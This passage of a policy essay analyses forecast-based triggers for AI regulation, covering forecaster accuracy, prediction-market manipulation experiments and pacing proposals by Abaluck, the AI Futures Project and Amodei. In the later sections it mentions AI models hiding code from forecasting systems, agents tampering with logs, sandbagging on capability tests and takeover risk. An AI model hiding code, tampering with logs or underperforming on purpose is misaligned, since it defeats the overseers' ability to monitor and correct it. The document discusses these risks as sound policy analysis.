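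Forecasters do correct themselves, but perhaps not fast enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, experts' expectations for AI in 2040 rose by 0.20 of a level and superforecasters' by 0.39. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, was still 2050. A trigger set for two years before that date would fire in 2048.

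A trend line might be a better basis for a trigger than human judgement. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, and even their median forecast did not clearly beat it. The rule benefited from the many questions on slow-moving subjects, so it would not necessarily do as well on AI, where the trend has changed speed. Forecasters can also be too optimistic about technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

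AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done fairly well. This makes a forecast trigger harder to design, because the leaders have a stake in the outcome, but a panel that excludes them also loses people who know what is coming.

### From a test score to an epidemic

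The VCT is only one benchmark, and answering questions about virology is very different from making a virus. Epoch AI notes that existing tests arguably do not measure the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important. Nobody has shown that AI became dangerous in April 2025, when it reached a specified score on the VCT.

Forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work, where they overestimated how many novices could complete the core tasks with AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about the trial by Hong and colleagues before its results were known. Virologists expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the tasks and superforecasters expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. The differences between the groups are uncertain because the samples were small. A government therefore cannot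 correct its forecasts by moving every date five years earlier, because that would have fixed the error about virology questions but worsened the one about laboratory skills.

The median forecasts were a baseline risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% if AI reached the VCT level by early 2026. A consistent forecaster's baseline must be at least 1.5% times the probability of AI reaching that level by then, so these figures imply a probability of no more than 20%. (This simplifies by treating the median answers as one person's views.) Once AI had reached the level, the baseline should have risen to about 1.5%.

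The risk estimate did not rise, at least in the later survey. The median respondent in the study by Parry and colleagues, answering after August 2025, again put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. Among the 65 people who answered a second time after learning the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. The comparison is rough, because the participants differed and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score, and others may have trusted the safeguards that companies had since added. Forecasters may also have overestimated how much the test mattered, and the 1.5% may have been too high.

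The 1.5% may also include risks from faster progress in every other field, because people who imagined AI matching top virologists by early 2026 were probably imagining that progress too. Preventing AI from answering virology questions would not remove those risks. Alexander gives the similar example of asking whether the economy will be worse if one party wins an election. It may be worse because a bad economy helped that party to win.

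Even so, the conditional estimate was more useful than the date. It led the researchers to identify and run a worthwhile test, and it gave governments a rough size for the risk, which a test score alone cannot do. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also estimates the risk from possible AI capabilities, with figures of 0.15% to 1.0% a year for epidemics started by lone attackers. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with a survey for that analysis, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

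The choice of forecast would have determined when a trigger fired. A rule to act when the estimated yearly risk passes 1% would not have fired on the experts' overall estimate of 0.3%, which was low because they assumed that capable AI was probably years away. A two-signal trigger could have combined their estimate of 1.5% for the case in which AI reached the VCT level with the test result showing that it had. It would have fired as soon as both were available, even though the forecasters had the date wrong by about five years.

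The same approach would work for laboratory trials. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what the risk would be if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median answer was 0.7%, or 1.3% if half of the novices with AI succeeded. The forecasters expect only 7% to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A government that decided now how to respond to a 25% result would not have to rely on those dates, but it would have to pay for the trial to be repeated often enough to detect the increase.

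## Experiments on manipulating forecasts that decide policy

Forecasters misjudged the virology test by years, although apparently nobody had tried to influence them. If a forecast can delay a product launch, the developer has a reason to try to influence it. The danger depends on how easily people can distort the forecast and whether anyone else can profit from correcting it.

### What a false forecast costs

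One common way to pay forecasters is a *quadratic scoring rule*, under which the penalty grows with the square of the error. If the stake is K, a forecaster who reports a probability q loses K(1 − q)² if the event happens and Kq² if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is p does best by reporting p. Reporting q instead adds an expected loss of

K(q − p)².

A forecaster who cares only about the payment therefore does best by reporting honestly, but small lies cost very little. Suppose a company must delay a launch if the forecast risk is 10% or more. The stake is $10,000, and every forecaster believes the risk is 12%.

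| What decides | Who misreports | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | That forecaster reports just under 10% | $4 |
| Average of 20 forecasters | Four report zero | $144 each, $576 in total |
| Average of 20 forecasters | All 20 report just under 10% | $4 each, $80 in total |
| Median of 20 forecasters | Eleven report just under 10% | $4 each, $44 in total |

An average gives some protection against a few liars, since three forecasters who report zero lower it only to 10.2%. Four could push it below the trigger threshold by reporting just under 2%, at a cost of about $100 each. A median resists a minority better, because at least ten of the 20 forecasters have to take part, but a majority can shift it at almost no cost.

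These sums are tiny compared with what a launch is worth. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in more than $270 million a day. If the delay would cost a company just $10 million, the stake would have to be $25 billion ($10 million divided by 0.02²) for the two-point lie to cost as much.

A forecaster's track record also offers little protection. It would take more than a thousand resolved questions of this kind to distinguish someone who says 10% from someone who says 12%. Larger lies are easier to spot, since four reports of zero stand out beside sixteen of 12%. But close to the threshold, where a small lie is enough, the scoring rule mainly rewards effort and gives almost no protection against a bribe. Organisers would have to rely on choosing forecasters without a stake and banning side payments.

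### Laboratory markets

In a prediction market, by contrast, other people can bet against a false forecast. Traders buy and sell contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of about 12%. If someone pushes the price down to 9 cents, better-informed traders can buy the underpriced contracts.

People worried about manipulation long before they considered using such markets for AI policy. In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned Policy Analysis Market amid concerns that terrorists might trade to distract attention from their real targets, as Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) recount in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

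Early experiments suggested that prediction markets could withstand manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) set up a laboratory market in which some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew that these traders wanted to raise the price and allowed for it, so the market was no less accurate. Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who could not trade and had to forecast an asset's value from its price. Some traders now earned a bonus when observers chose a particular answer. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

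However, the manipulators in both experiments had to bear their own trading losses, and each had a reason to leave the costly trades to the others. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) removed both restraints and deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulators.

In the experiment, participants traded an asset worth either 100 or nothing. Each of eight traders received a private hint that was right two thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the market and divided a budget between the two outcomes, under a payment rule that rewarded them for reporting their honest beliefs. In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator knew the true outcome and held a third of all the money. The manipulator kept no trading profits and was instead paid more when forecasters put more of their budget on the wrong outcome.

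The market stopped working when manipulators took part. Without them, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints was 0.69. It was still 0.59 in a separate session in which ordinary traders had 50% more money, so extra cash alone did not explain the failure. With manipulators, it was 0.02. Forecasters with no previous experience did worse than guessing, with a correlation of −0.51 between their forecasts and the truth. The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds.

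The result shows that manipulation can destroy a market's value, but it is little evidence of how often this would happen, because Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, with the same eight traders throughout a session. They did find some warning signs, such as a rise in trading from about 16 to 26 transactions a round when a manipulator was active. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers. The bids and offers remained informative, and the most successful forecasters followed them and ignored prices. A regulator could do the same, although a manipulator who knew this would presumably place misleading bids as well.

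Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied the people who act on the market price. They ran 14 sessions with 12 participants each, and 196 markets in total. In each session, eight participants traded contracts on three possible states of the world, and four "managers" then voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and keeping the status quo earned 100. In about half of the markets, two of the traders stood to gain 1,000 units each if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

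The contract for the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets without manipulators. That share fell to 75% when everyone knew manipulators were present, and to 68% when people knew only that they might be. In markets with manipulators, 21% to 26% of votes went to the policy the manipulators wanted, compared with 4% to 7% in markets without them.

Suspicion of manipulation also lowered managers' earnings. When managers did not know whether there were manipulators, and there were none, backing the highest-priced contract would have earned them 374 units on average. Their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less. In markets with manipulators, following the price would still have beaten the status quo on average, but managers often voted against the price and ended up with less than 100 units.

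This modestly favours automatic triggers. An official who is free to second-guess a forecast may ignore good information, and a company that dislikes the forecast need only raise doubts about it. But the advantage holds only on average. In five of the 14 sessions, an automatic trigger would have followed manipulated prices when managers would have done better to keep the status quo.

### Live markets

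Laboratory markets last minutes, so they cannot show whether a distortion would survive for weeks. Earlier studies of historical election markets suggested that it would not, since they generally found that prices soon recovered. However, researchers could not observe what the price would have been without the manipulation.

Rasooly and Rozzi solved this problem by manipulating prices at random. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they placed bets in 817 markets, many about AI, on the forecasting site Manifold. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in one group, pushed it down by 5 in another, and left a third group alone. Traders on Manifold used a site currency that they could convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi included only markets that they could move by 5 points with $2 or less of this currency.

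| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders corrected a quarter of the distortion in the first week, but more than half remained after two months. Among markets still open by then, prices that bets had lowered were about 2.6 points below those in the untouched group. If this average applied to a market at 12%, a single bet would leave the price at about 9.4% two months later, still under a 10% trigger.

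Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this partly to traders learning from the price. A trader who sees a price of 7% may assume that somebody knows something and lower their own estimate, so fewer people are willing to bet against the change. In the paper's simulations, prices did not recover at all when traders took their beliefs entirely from the market. Consistent with this, traders corrected 47% of the distortion in a week in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, compared with 23% elsewhere, though the difference was only marginally significant. Markets with more traders also recovered faster. Forecasts of AI catastrophe may be especially vulnerable because traders have so little direct evidence to check the price against.

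The effect also appeared when real money was at stake. In a follow-up with 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, the researchers moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72 per market and never more than $175. Prices in the markets they had pushed up stayed above prices in those they had pushed down on every recorded day. Prices may have recovered faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

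Markets in the main experiment had an average of 27 traders. A market that governments relied on would probably attract many more, which might make it harder to manipulate. But the experiment may also understate the risk of manipulation. The researchers placed only one bet in each market, whereas a determined company could keep betting. They also left out most questions that would resolve after 2025, noting that very long-run markets may be easier to manipulate. Many questions about AI risk are long-run.

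A trigger that responds to a single day's price is also easier to set off than to suppress. A rival who wants a competitor to stop needs to push the price above the threshold only once, but the competitor has to keep it below the threshold for as long as the rule applies. Using the average price over a month would make brief spikes less useful, but it would do less about lasting distortions, and most of these distortions lasted.

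### The case that manipulators improve a market

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. In their model, one trader wants the price to be near a target that the other traders do not know but can roughly predict. If they expect this trader to aim 3 points too low, they correct for those 3 points, so the expected part of the manipulation has no effect on the price.

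The unpredictable part of a manipulator's trading remains and resembles random trading. Random trades lose money to people with better information, so the chance to win a manipulator's money encourages others to do research and bet more. The manipulator in effect subsidizes accuracy. The subsidy grows as other traders become less certain of the manipulator's target, and average accuracy can rise.

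Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* applies this to markets on climate change. The commentator Matthew Yglesias had objected that fossil-fuel interests would willingly lose money on such a market to weaken support for clean-energy laws. Hanson accepts that a particular trade can move the price, but he claims that prices will be more accurate on average when everyone knows that somebody may want to manipulate the market. He adds that this is not an "absolute guarantee".

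The experiments by Deck and colleagues and by Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the subsidy works only under certain conditions. They do not refute this argument, because nobody new could join Deck and colleagues' markets or do more research, and Rasooly and Rozzi's markets offered little profit to anyone who noticed the distortion.

Traders can correct a manipulated price only if they have enough money to bet against the manipulator. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from markets with strict limits on how much each person can bet, and that well-funded traders may be able to keep prices out of line with the evidence for some time. An AI developer could have far more to spend than everyone betting against it. Limits on individual bets would restrain the developer, but also the traders correcting the price, and the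 developer could try to get around the limits by trading through others.

The developer may also know more than other traders do. Hanson and Oprea's subsidy comes from a trader whose orders carry no information, whereas the manipulators in the laboratory knew the true outcome, which may be why they so often made money. A developer that has seen its own unreleased model is in a similar position. If it sells contracts that pay out after an accident, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is distorting the price or has good reason to think the model is safe.

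Questions must also resolve reasonably soon. Suppose a manipulator pushes a contract worth 12 cents down to 9 cents. Buying it at that price gives an expected profit of a third, which is excellent if the question resolves next month. If it resolves in five years, the expected return is only about 6% a year, with an 88% chance of losing everything. The incentive to buy is even weaker for a true catastrophe, because the winners may not survive to collect. Such a market could underestimate the risk even if nobody manipulated it.

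Finally, the question must resolve without manipulation. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) documents traders who bet on the price of an asset and then changed the outcome by trading the asset just before the deadline. A developer might influence the answer to a question about its own model by choosing when to publish a test result or how to classify an incident. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to run the test and decide the answer.

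### Forecasts that prevent their own test

Organisers can score a conditional forecast of the harm from releasing a model without a given safeguard only if the company releases the model without that safeguard. If the forecast triggers a delay, nobody learns whether it was right.

This makes exaggeration nearly free. Suppose all 20 people on a panel believe the risk is 6%, with the same 10% trigger and $10,000 stake, but one secretly works for a rival and reports 100%. The average rises to 10.7%, the trigger fires and the organisers cancel the question. The false report costs nothing, although the expected penalty would have been $8,836 if the release had gone ahead. Someone who lies to stop the trigger from firing still faces the usual penalty, though it is small. Using the median instead of the average would stop a single exaggerator, but not a majority of the panel.

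Organisers could instead ask for the overall chance of harm, taking into account whatever the government does. They could then score every forecast, but a sharp trigger can make any forecast wrong once people act on it. Suppose the risk is 12% without a safeguard and 2% with it. A forecast of 12% triggers the safeguard, which lowers the risk to 2%, while a forecast of 2% leaves the safeguard out, so the risk stays at 12%.

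Even a forecaster who wants only a good score may exaggerate a risk if a high forecast triggers a safeguard. Suppose the risk is 5% without the safeguard and 1% with it. If a lone forecaster reports 5%, the safeguard isn't triggered and the expected loss on a $10,000 stake is $475. If the same forecaster reports 10%, the safeguard is triggered and the expected loss falls to $180, because harm is now so unlikely that the outcome is easier to predict.

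Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, find a related bias in forecasts of quantities such as inflation. When the forecaster is unsure how strongly a policymaker will react, the forecast itself affects how variable the outcome is. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can then lower the expected error by making the forecast less sensitive to the evidence, which biases it. The bias disappears if the reaction is fully predictable. This supports fixing the response in advance, although the fully predictable trigger in the example above also caused problems because it was so abrupt.

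A better solution is to ask forecasters about something that people will observe whether or not the trigger fires. For example, a laboratory can measure how much a model helps novices even if the company never releases it, and the organisers could pay forecasters for predicting the result within months. These forecasts would have the deadlines and scores that conditional forecasts lack, but they would predict something narrower than the amount of real-world harm.

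### Responding less to a signal people can game

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly a decision-maker should respond to data that people can manipulate. In their model, a person has a true quality η and a separate ability γ to game the system. The decision-maker sees only

x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate and β is how strongly the decision responds to them. A stronger response gives people more reason to game the data, so the data become less informative.

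In their main example, m is 1 and true quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. The errors below follow from their formula.

| Rule | Response β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Take the data at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep readjusting as people adapt, until the rule settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best rule set in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking the data at face value is no better here than ignoring them. A decision-maker who keeps readjusting does much better but still responds too strongly. At 0.68 the rule makes the best use of the data available, so weakening it slightly does almost no harm and brings an immediate benefit by reducing gaming. As data become easier to manipulate, the best response in this example falls towards zero.

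The decision-maker also has to stick to the weaker rule. Once people have adjusted to the 0.59 rule, the data are more reliable, and the decision-maker is tempted to respond at 0.74. If people expect that, they will go back to gaming the data. A trigger can help because it commits the government before the forecast arrives.

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear response rules, so their result does not apply directly to a threshold. But the same reasoning counts against a sharp threshold. With a threshold at 10%, the response is the same for forecasts of 11% and 40% but switches completely between 10.1% and 9.9%, where a very small lie is enough to change it.

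A regulator could scale the response to the forecast. If the required delay grew steadily from nothing at 5% to its full length at 15%, lowering a forecast from 12% to 10% would remove only a fifth of the full delay. For actions that a company cannot take partially, the regulator could pick the threshold at random from that range after the forecasts were submitted. The same two-point lie would then lower the chance that the action was required by 20 percentage points.

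Even when the response is spread out, it isn't safe to tie an expensive action to a forecast. With the $10 million delay from earlier, keeping a lone forecaster's lies within two points would still take a stake of $2.5 billion, a tenth of what the sharp threshold needed. Lowering the value of lying helps more. A forecast could trigger extra tests or early work on safeguards, as in OpenAI's framework, while the delay itself depends on harder evidence. Companies would then have much less reason to interfere with the forecast.

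A real objection to weak responses is that a regulator may miss a genuine warning. Frankel and Kartik count errors in both directions equally, but failing to stop a catastrophe could be far worse than delaying a safe product. If the best-funded interested parties mostly want the trigger not to fire, a regulator might reasonably keep a firm threshold but set it lower. With a 5% threshold, a forecaster who believes the probability is 12% has to understate it by seven points to avoid firing the trigger, which costs $49 instead of $4 and is easier to notice. Honest forecasts of 6% would then also fire the trigger, which is acceptable if the trigger requires another round of tests but hard to defend if it requires a long pause.

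## The 2026 proposals to regulate AI by forecast risk

A company with billions at stake could probably shift a human forecast quite cheaply. In June, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposed in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that AI systems do most of the forecasting instead. A company cannot bribe them in the ordinary way, and they could read far more of its internal records than a human panel could. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to slow AI development, including a ceiling on forecast risk. In November, Anthropic adopted a short waiting period that needs no forecast.

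### Abaluck's scheme

Abaluck's complaint about if-then commitments is that they wait for a capability to appear. The capability may be a poor guide to danger, or it may appear only after a model has crossed some other dangerous line that nobody was measuring. His scheme works as follows:

1. A government agency, or an outside body under contract to it, builds several forecasting systems from leading AI models.
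2. Every leading developer gives these systems read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each system independently estimates the probability of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the company continues its current and planned work.
4. A rule fixed in advance combines the different risks into one headline number, for example by taking the largest.
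5. If the number crosses a threshold, the company pauses work on more capable models, and human auditors examine its safety.
6. The company may resume once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

Basing the restart on the risk of resuming prevents a cycle of pauses and restarts. A pause lowers the current risk, so a rule based on current risk would let the company restart at once, which would raise the risk and trigger another pause.

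The scheme can give at most 12 months' warning, because its longest forecast covers only the next 12 months. In the earlier invented case, where safeguards take nine months to build, that leaves at most three months to spare. The 1-month and 3-month forecasts would come too late to build such safeguards, but they could still justify a pause, which a company can start within days.

Using the largest risk as the headline figure prevents low forecasts for one danger from diluting a high forecast for another. However, it understates the combined risk. If three independent risks are each 4%, the headline is 4%, but the chance that at least one of the disasters happens is about 11.5%. Abaluck offers the maximum only as an example, and he does not specify how to combine different systems' estimates of the same risk.

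### A forecast in five parts

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. His sample question concerns GPT-7, a future OpenAI model.

| Part | Content in the sample forecast |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI makes GPT-7 generally available to software developers before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards |
| Outcome | A biological incident with AI assistance kills at least 1 million people |
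| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The missing safeguards include training GPT-7 to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask high-risk biology questions, and restricting access by type of user.

Counting a disaster only if GPT-7 contributed to it addresses a weakness of the conditional forecasts about virology, which may have included dangers from every other kind of AI progress. But investigators would have to establish GPT-7's role after a million deaths, possibly without the attacker's records. The time allowed for a disaster also depends on the release date, ranging from 17 months for a release on 1 January 2028 to 12 months for one at the end of May.

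If OpenAI adds the safeguards, as a regulator would presumably want, the forecast's condition will not be met and nobody can score the forecast. The regulator would then need a second forecast for GPT-7 with the safeguards in place. Even if OpenAI released the model without them, there would usually be no disaster, whether the correct forecast was 1% or 0.01%.

Abaluck also acknowledges that a forecast of what happens if work continues can show that some action is needed, but not which action would help. Choosing an action requires comparing the risk under different policies, and those estimates would depend heavily on each policy's details.

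### How well AI systems forecast

Abaluck tested the general ability of AI forecasters with data from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of general questions. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The best AI systems of 2025 and 2026 scored about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters.

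If researchers pick the best of many systems after seeing the results, they may pick one that was merely lucky. To avoid this common error, Abaluck also scored the system that looked best judging by earlier questions alone. It still beat the best systems of 2024 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013).

The comparison with people is less direct. People answered questions only in July 2024, so Abaluck had to link that round to later ones through two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Their scores differed by a stable amount across six shared rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's own analysis, mentioned earlier, was more favourable to AI. But neither result shows much about forecasting developments in AI, and the top AI forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, as people did.

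Inside information might improve forecasts more than general skill does. In 2025 OpenAI had access to its own unreleased models, and its biology warning was far more timely than the outside experts' forecasts. Abaluck's systems would have the same kind of access at every company and could update their forecasts far more often than a panel.

Before regulators rely on them, Abaluck would test them on smaller events that happen often enough to produce a track record:

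- the release dates of major models, and how unreleased models score on future benchmarks
- how much an AI system can speed up the training of another model
- performance on laboratory troubleshooting tests, and security failures short of a disaster
- how often a model with a fixed budget persuades people to do something costly, such as buying a product

The systems would have to beat superforecasters or prediction markets on the same questions. Humans would supplement the systems with less frequent forecasts until the systems are at least as good as superforecasters. Abaluck would also feed market prices into the systems, and suggests that companies give employees money that they must use to trade on internal markets.

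This is a sensible test of whether inside access helps, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts of disasters. Forecasters could be well calibrated on release dates, where probabilities of 30% or 70% are common, and still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare events. Showing that events a system rates at 1% happen 2% of the time would take roughly 800 resolved questions. Those questions would also have to resemble the disaster, and questions about release dates do not.

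### What an interested party could still influence

Automating the forecast removes the side payments that could corrupt a human panel. A company would instead try to influence what the forecasting systems read and the regulator's choice of systems and threshold.

Because the company writes the records, it could leave awkward results out of its research notes or discuss them only in meetings. Abaluck would punish wilful concealment with large fines, the loss of permission to train or release leading models, and in some cases criminal charges. Auditors would regularly check that the records were complete. These measures should deter a company from deleting a file, but it is much harder to prove that someone deliberately avoided writing one.

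If the forecasting systems are built from models that anyone can buy access to, a company could also test drafts of its safety documents on the same models and keep the wording that produces the lowest risk estimate. The company would not have withheld any facts, so the penalties for concealment might not apply. The best protection is probably to base forecasts mainly on raw data, such as training logs, and give little weight to documents that the company wrote to reassure people.

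A company's models might also hide code from the forecasters, and Abaluck concedes that regulators probably cannot entirely prevent this. He wants the forecasters to allow for the possibility, and wants tighter constraints on any model caught hiding code. The concern was realistic, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs the following month.

He proposes that the agency use forecasting models from different sources, keep their identities secret from the companies, and raise an alarm at any sign that a company's model was communicating with a forecaster. The forecasters would run in a sealed environment and send out only their probabilities, plus explanations for the regulator. This would also prevent a forecaster built on Anthropic's Claude, for example, from leaking OpenAI's code.

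Few companies build models good enough to serve as forecasters, and the trigger would restrain those same companies. A forecaster built from a company's own model might be too lenient, while one built from a rival's might be too severe. Systems trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so five of them could provide much less information than five independent forecasters. Sealing the explanations protects trade secrets but prevents the public from checking why a trigger did or did not fire.

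The threshold is the part most open to ordinary lobbying. Abaluck says that regulators should act immediately if the chance of human extinction within a year exceeds 10%, but he leaves the exact level for separate analysis because even a modest risk might justify a shutdown. A company that persuaded lawmakers to choose 10% instead of 2% would gain more than it could by distorting most individual forecasts. But the debate over the threshold would take place in public, before anyone knew which company would exceed it.

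This would probably be harder to manipulate than a panel with small payments, if the auditors are competent. But it also puts a lot of trust in systems that nobody has yet tested on the question that matters. As with human forecasts, it would be safer at first to let a rise in the forecast risk trigger only more tests or an audit.

### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals shortly after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the tools to deliberately pace AI development. It suggests the US government start with the simplest option and move towards better but more difficult ones, choosing either compute minimums or an age rule along the way. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) worked out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce such rules.

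| Option | Example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Whether any of it trains or improves models |
| Compute minimums | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power |
| Age rule | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models take part in research |
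| Risk ceiling | Each company may create at most a 1% existential risk per month | The danger itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

The compute minimums would leave companies 5% of their compute for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay for all of the work and share the results with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would set the safety minimum at about 5% at first and raise it once the publication rules worked. To keep companies from disguising research as serving customers, the proposal would also require them to agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by other companies' AI systems.

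The government would adjust the minimums as it measured the models' capabilities. This is a gradual evidence trigger, in which limits tighten as scores rise, with no single decisive threshold. Companies might train their models to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

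The nine-month age rule doesn't require measuring capability. It also resolves part of the dispute about the size of safety buffers, because the margin adjusts to the pace of progress. A nine-month-old model trails the newest by nine months of progress, however fast, so nobody has to agree on a growth rate beforehand. The rule has little effect if progress is slow, which might make it acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself.

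It would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging AI research could take part in that research. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as research assistance. Exemptions for safety work would be useful, but companies could dispute which work qualifies.

### A ceiling of 1% a month

In August the AI Futures Project considered the risk ceiling the best option in principle, because it would restrict a company only when its work was dangerous. Several outside organisations would get the same access as each company's employees and estimate the risk from that company over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to stay below the ceiling.

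The 1% comes from an example covering the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. In the example, assessors expect this period to last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each create a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%, close to the 40% target.

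However, safer development would probably take longer. If the same three companies stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the total risk would be about 60%. A monthly ceiling therefore needs to fall as development slows, or be combined with a limit on total risk. The AI Futures Project would already let the ceiling vary, because it expects the early months to be safer than the later ones.

At the permitted 1% a month, one company would create a risk of about 11% in a year, slightly more than the level at which Abaluck thinks immediate action is necessary. He refers to extinction, while the AI Futures Project also counts permanent loss of control. The AI Futures Project calls this level of risk enormously high and compares it with aviation, where US regulators allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It defends this level as what America might achieve alone if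 China does not slow down.

Even 1% may be hard to achieve. In Gan's model of the example, the risk from the final AI system without protection is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve that risk about 5.8 times. This would take at least 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to it, and a company that must stay ahead of its rivals can take at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured this productivity, so even a ceiling that looks like a fixed rule depends on a forecast of it.

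The AI Futures Project warns that companies will press the assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A badly run ceiling might also displace rules that are harder to game. One way to manipulate the result could be to change how much weight each assessor's estimate gets. Suppose three assessors estimate the monthly risk at 0.4%, 1% and 2%. With equal weights, the average is 1.13% and the company breaks the rule. If the most worried assessor gets a weight of 20% and the others get 40% each, the average is 0.96% and the company passes.

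The government could also abuse the system by pressuring assessors to punish a company it dislikes. Using the same weights for every company helps, but an assessor's judgement can still be biased in ways that nobody can prove. A compute limit that applies equally to everyone is harder to use against one company.

By November members of the group were arguing for simpler rules. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, wrote that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He argued that assessors under heavy commercial pressure would therefore approve dangerous models on weak arguments. He also feared that a rule that takes effect only when danger is near would leave too little room to slow down, which is the timing condition again.

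*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of companies' computing power that goes to improving capabilities at 15%, with auditors verifying how the companies use it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. The cap gives up the risk ceiling's main advantage because it treats careful and reckless companies the same. But an auditor can check how a company uses its chips much more easily than whether it creates a 0.9% or a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, so the trade seems good until risk estimates improve.

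### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 this had changed, and he thought even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of employees; companies and governments in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of development; and democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

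Abaluck's forecasting system can use only what someone has recorded. Evaluators embedded in the company could fill this gap by asking why an expected document does not exist. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

The November essay outlined a law that would require companies at or near the leading edge of AI to assess risks, accept outside testing and host embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, which would turn the if-then commitment into law. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

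His other proposal was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trained a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

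### Waiting without a forecast

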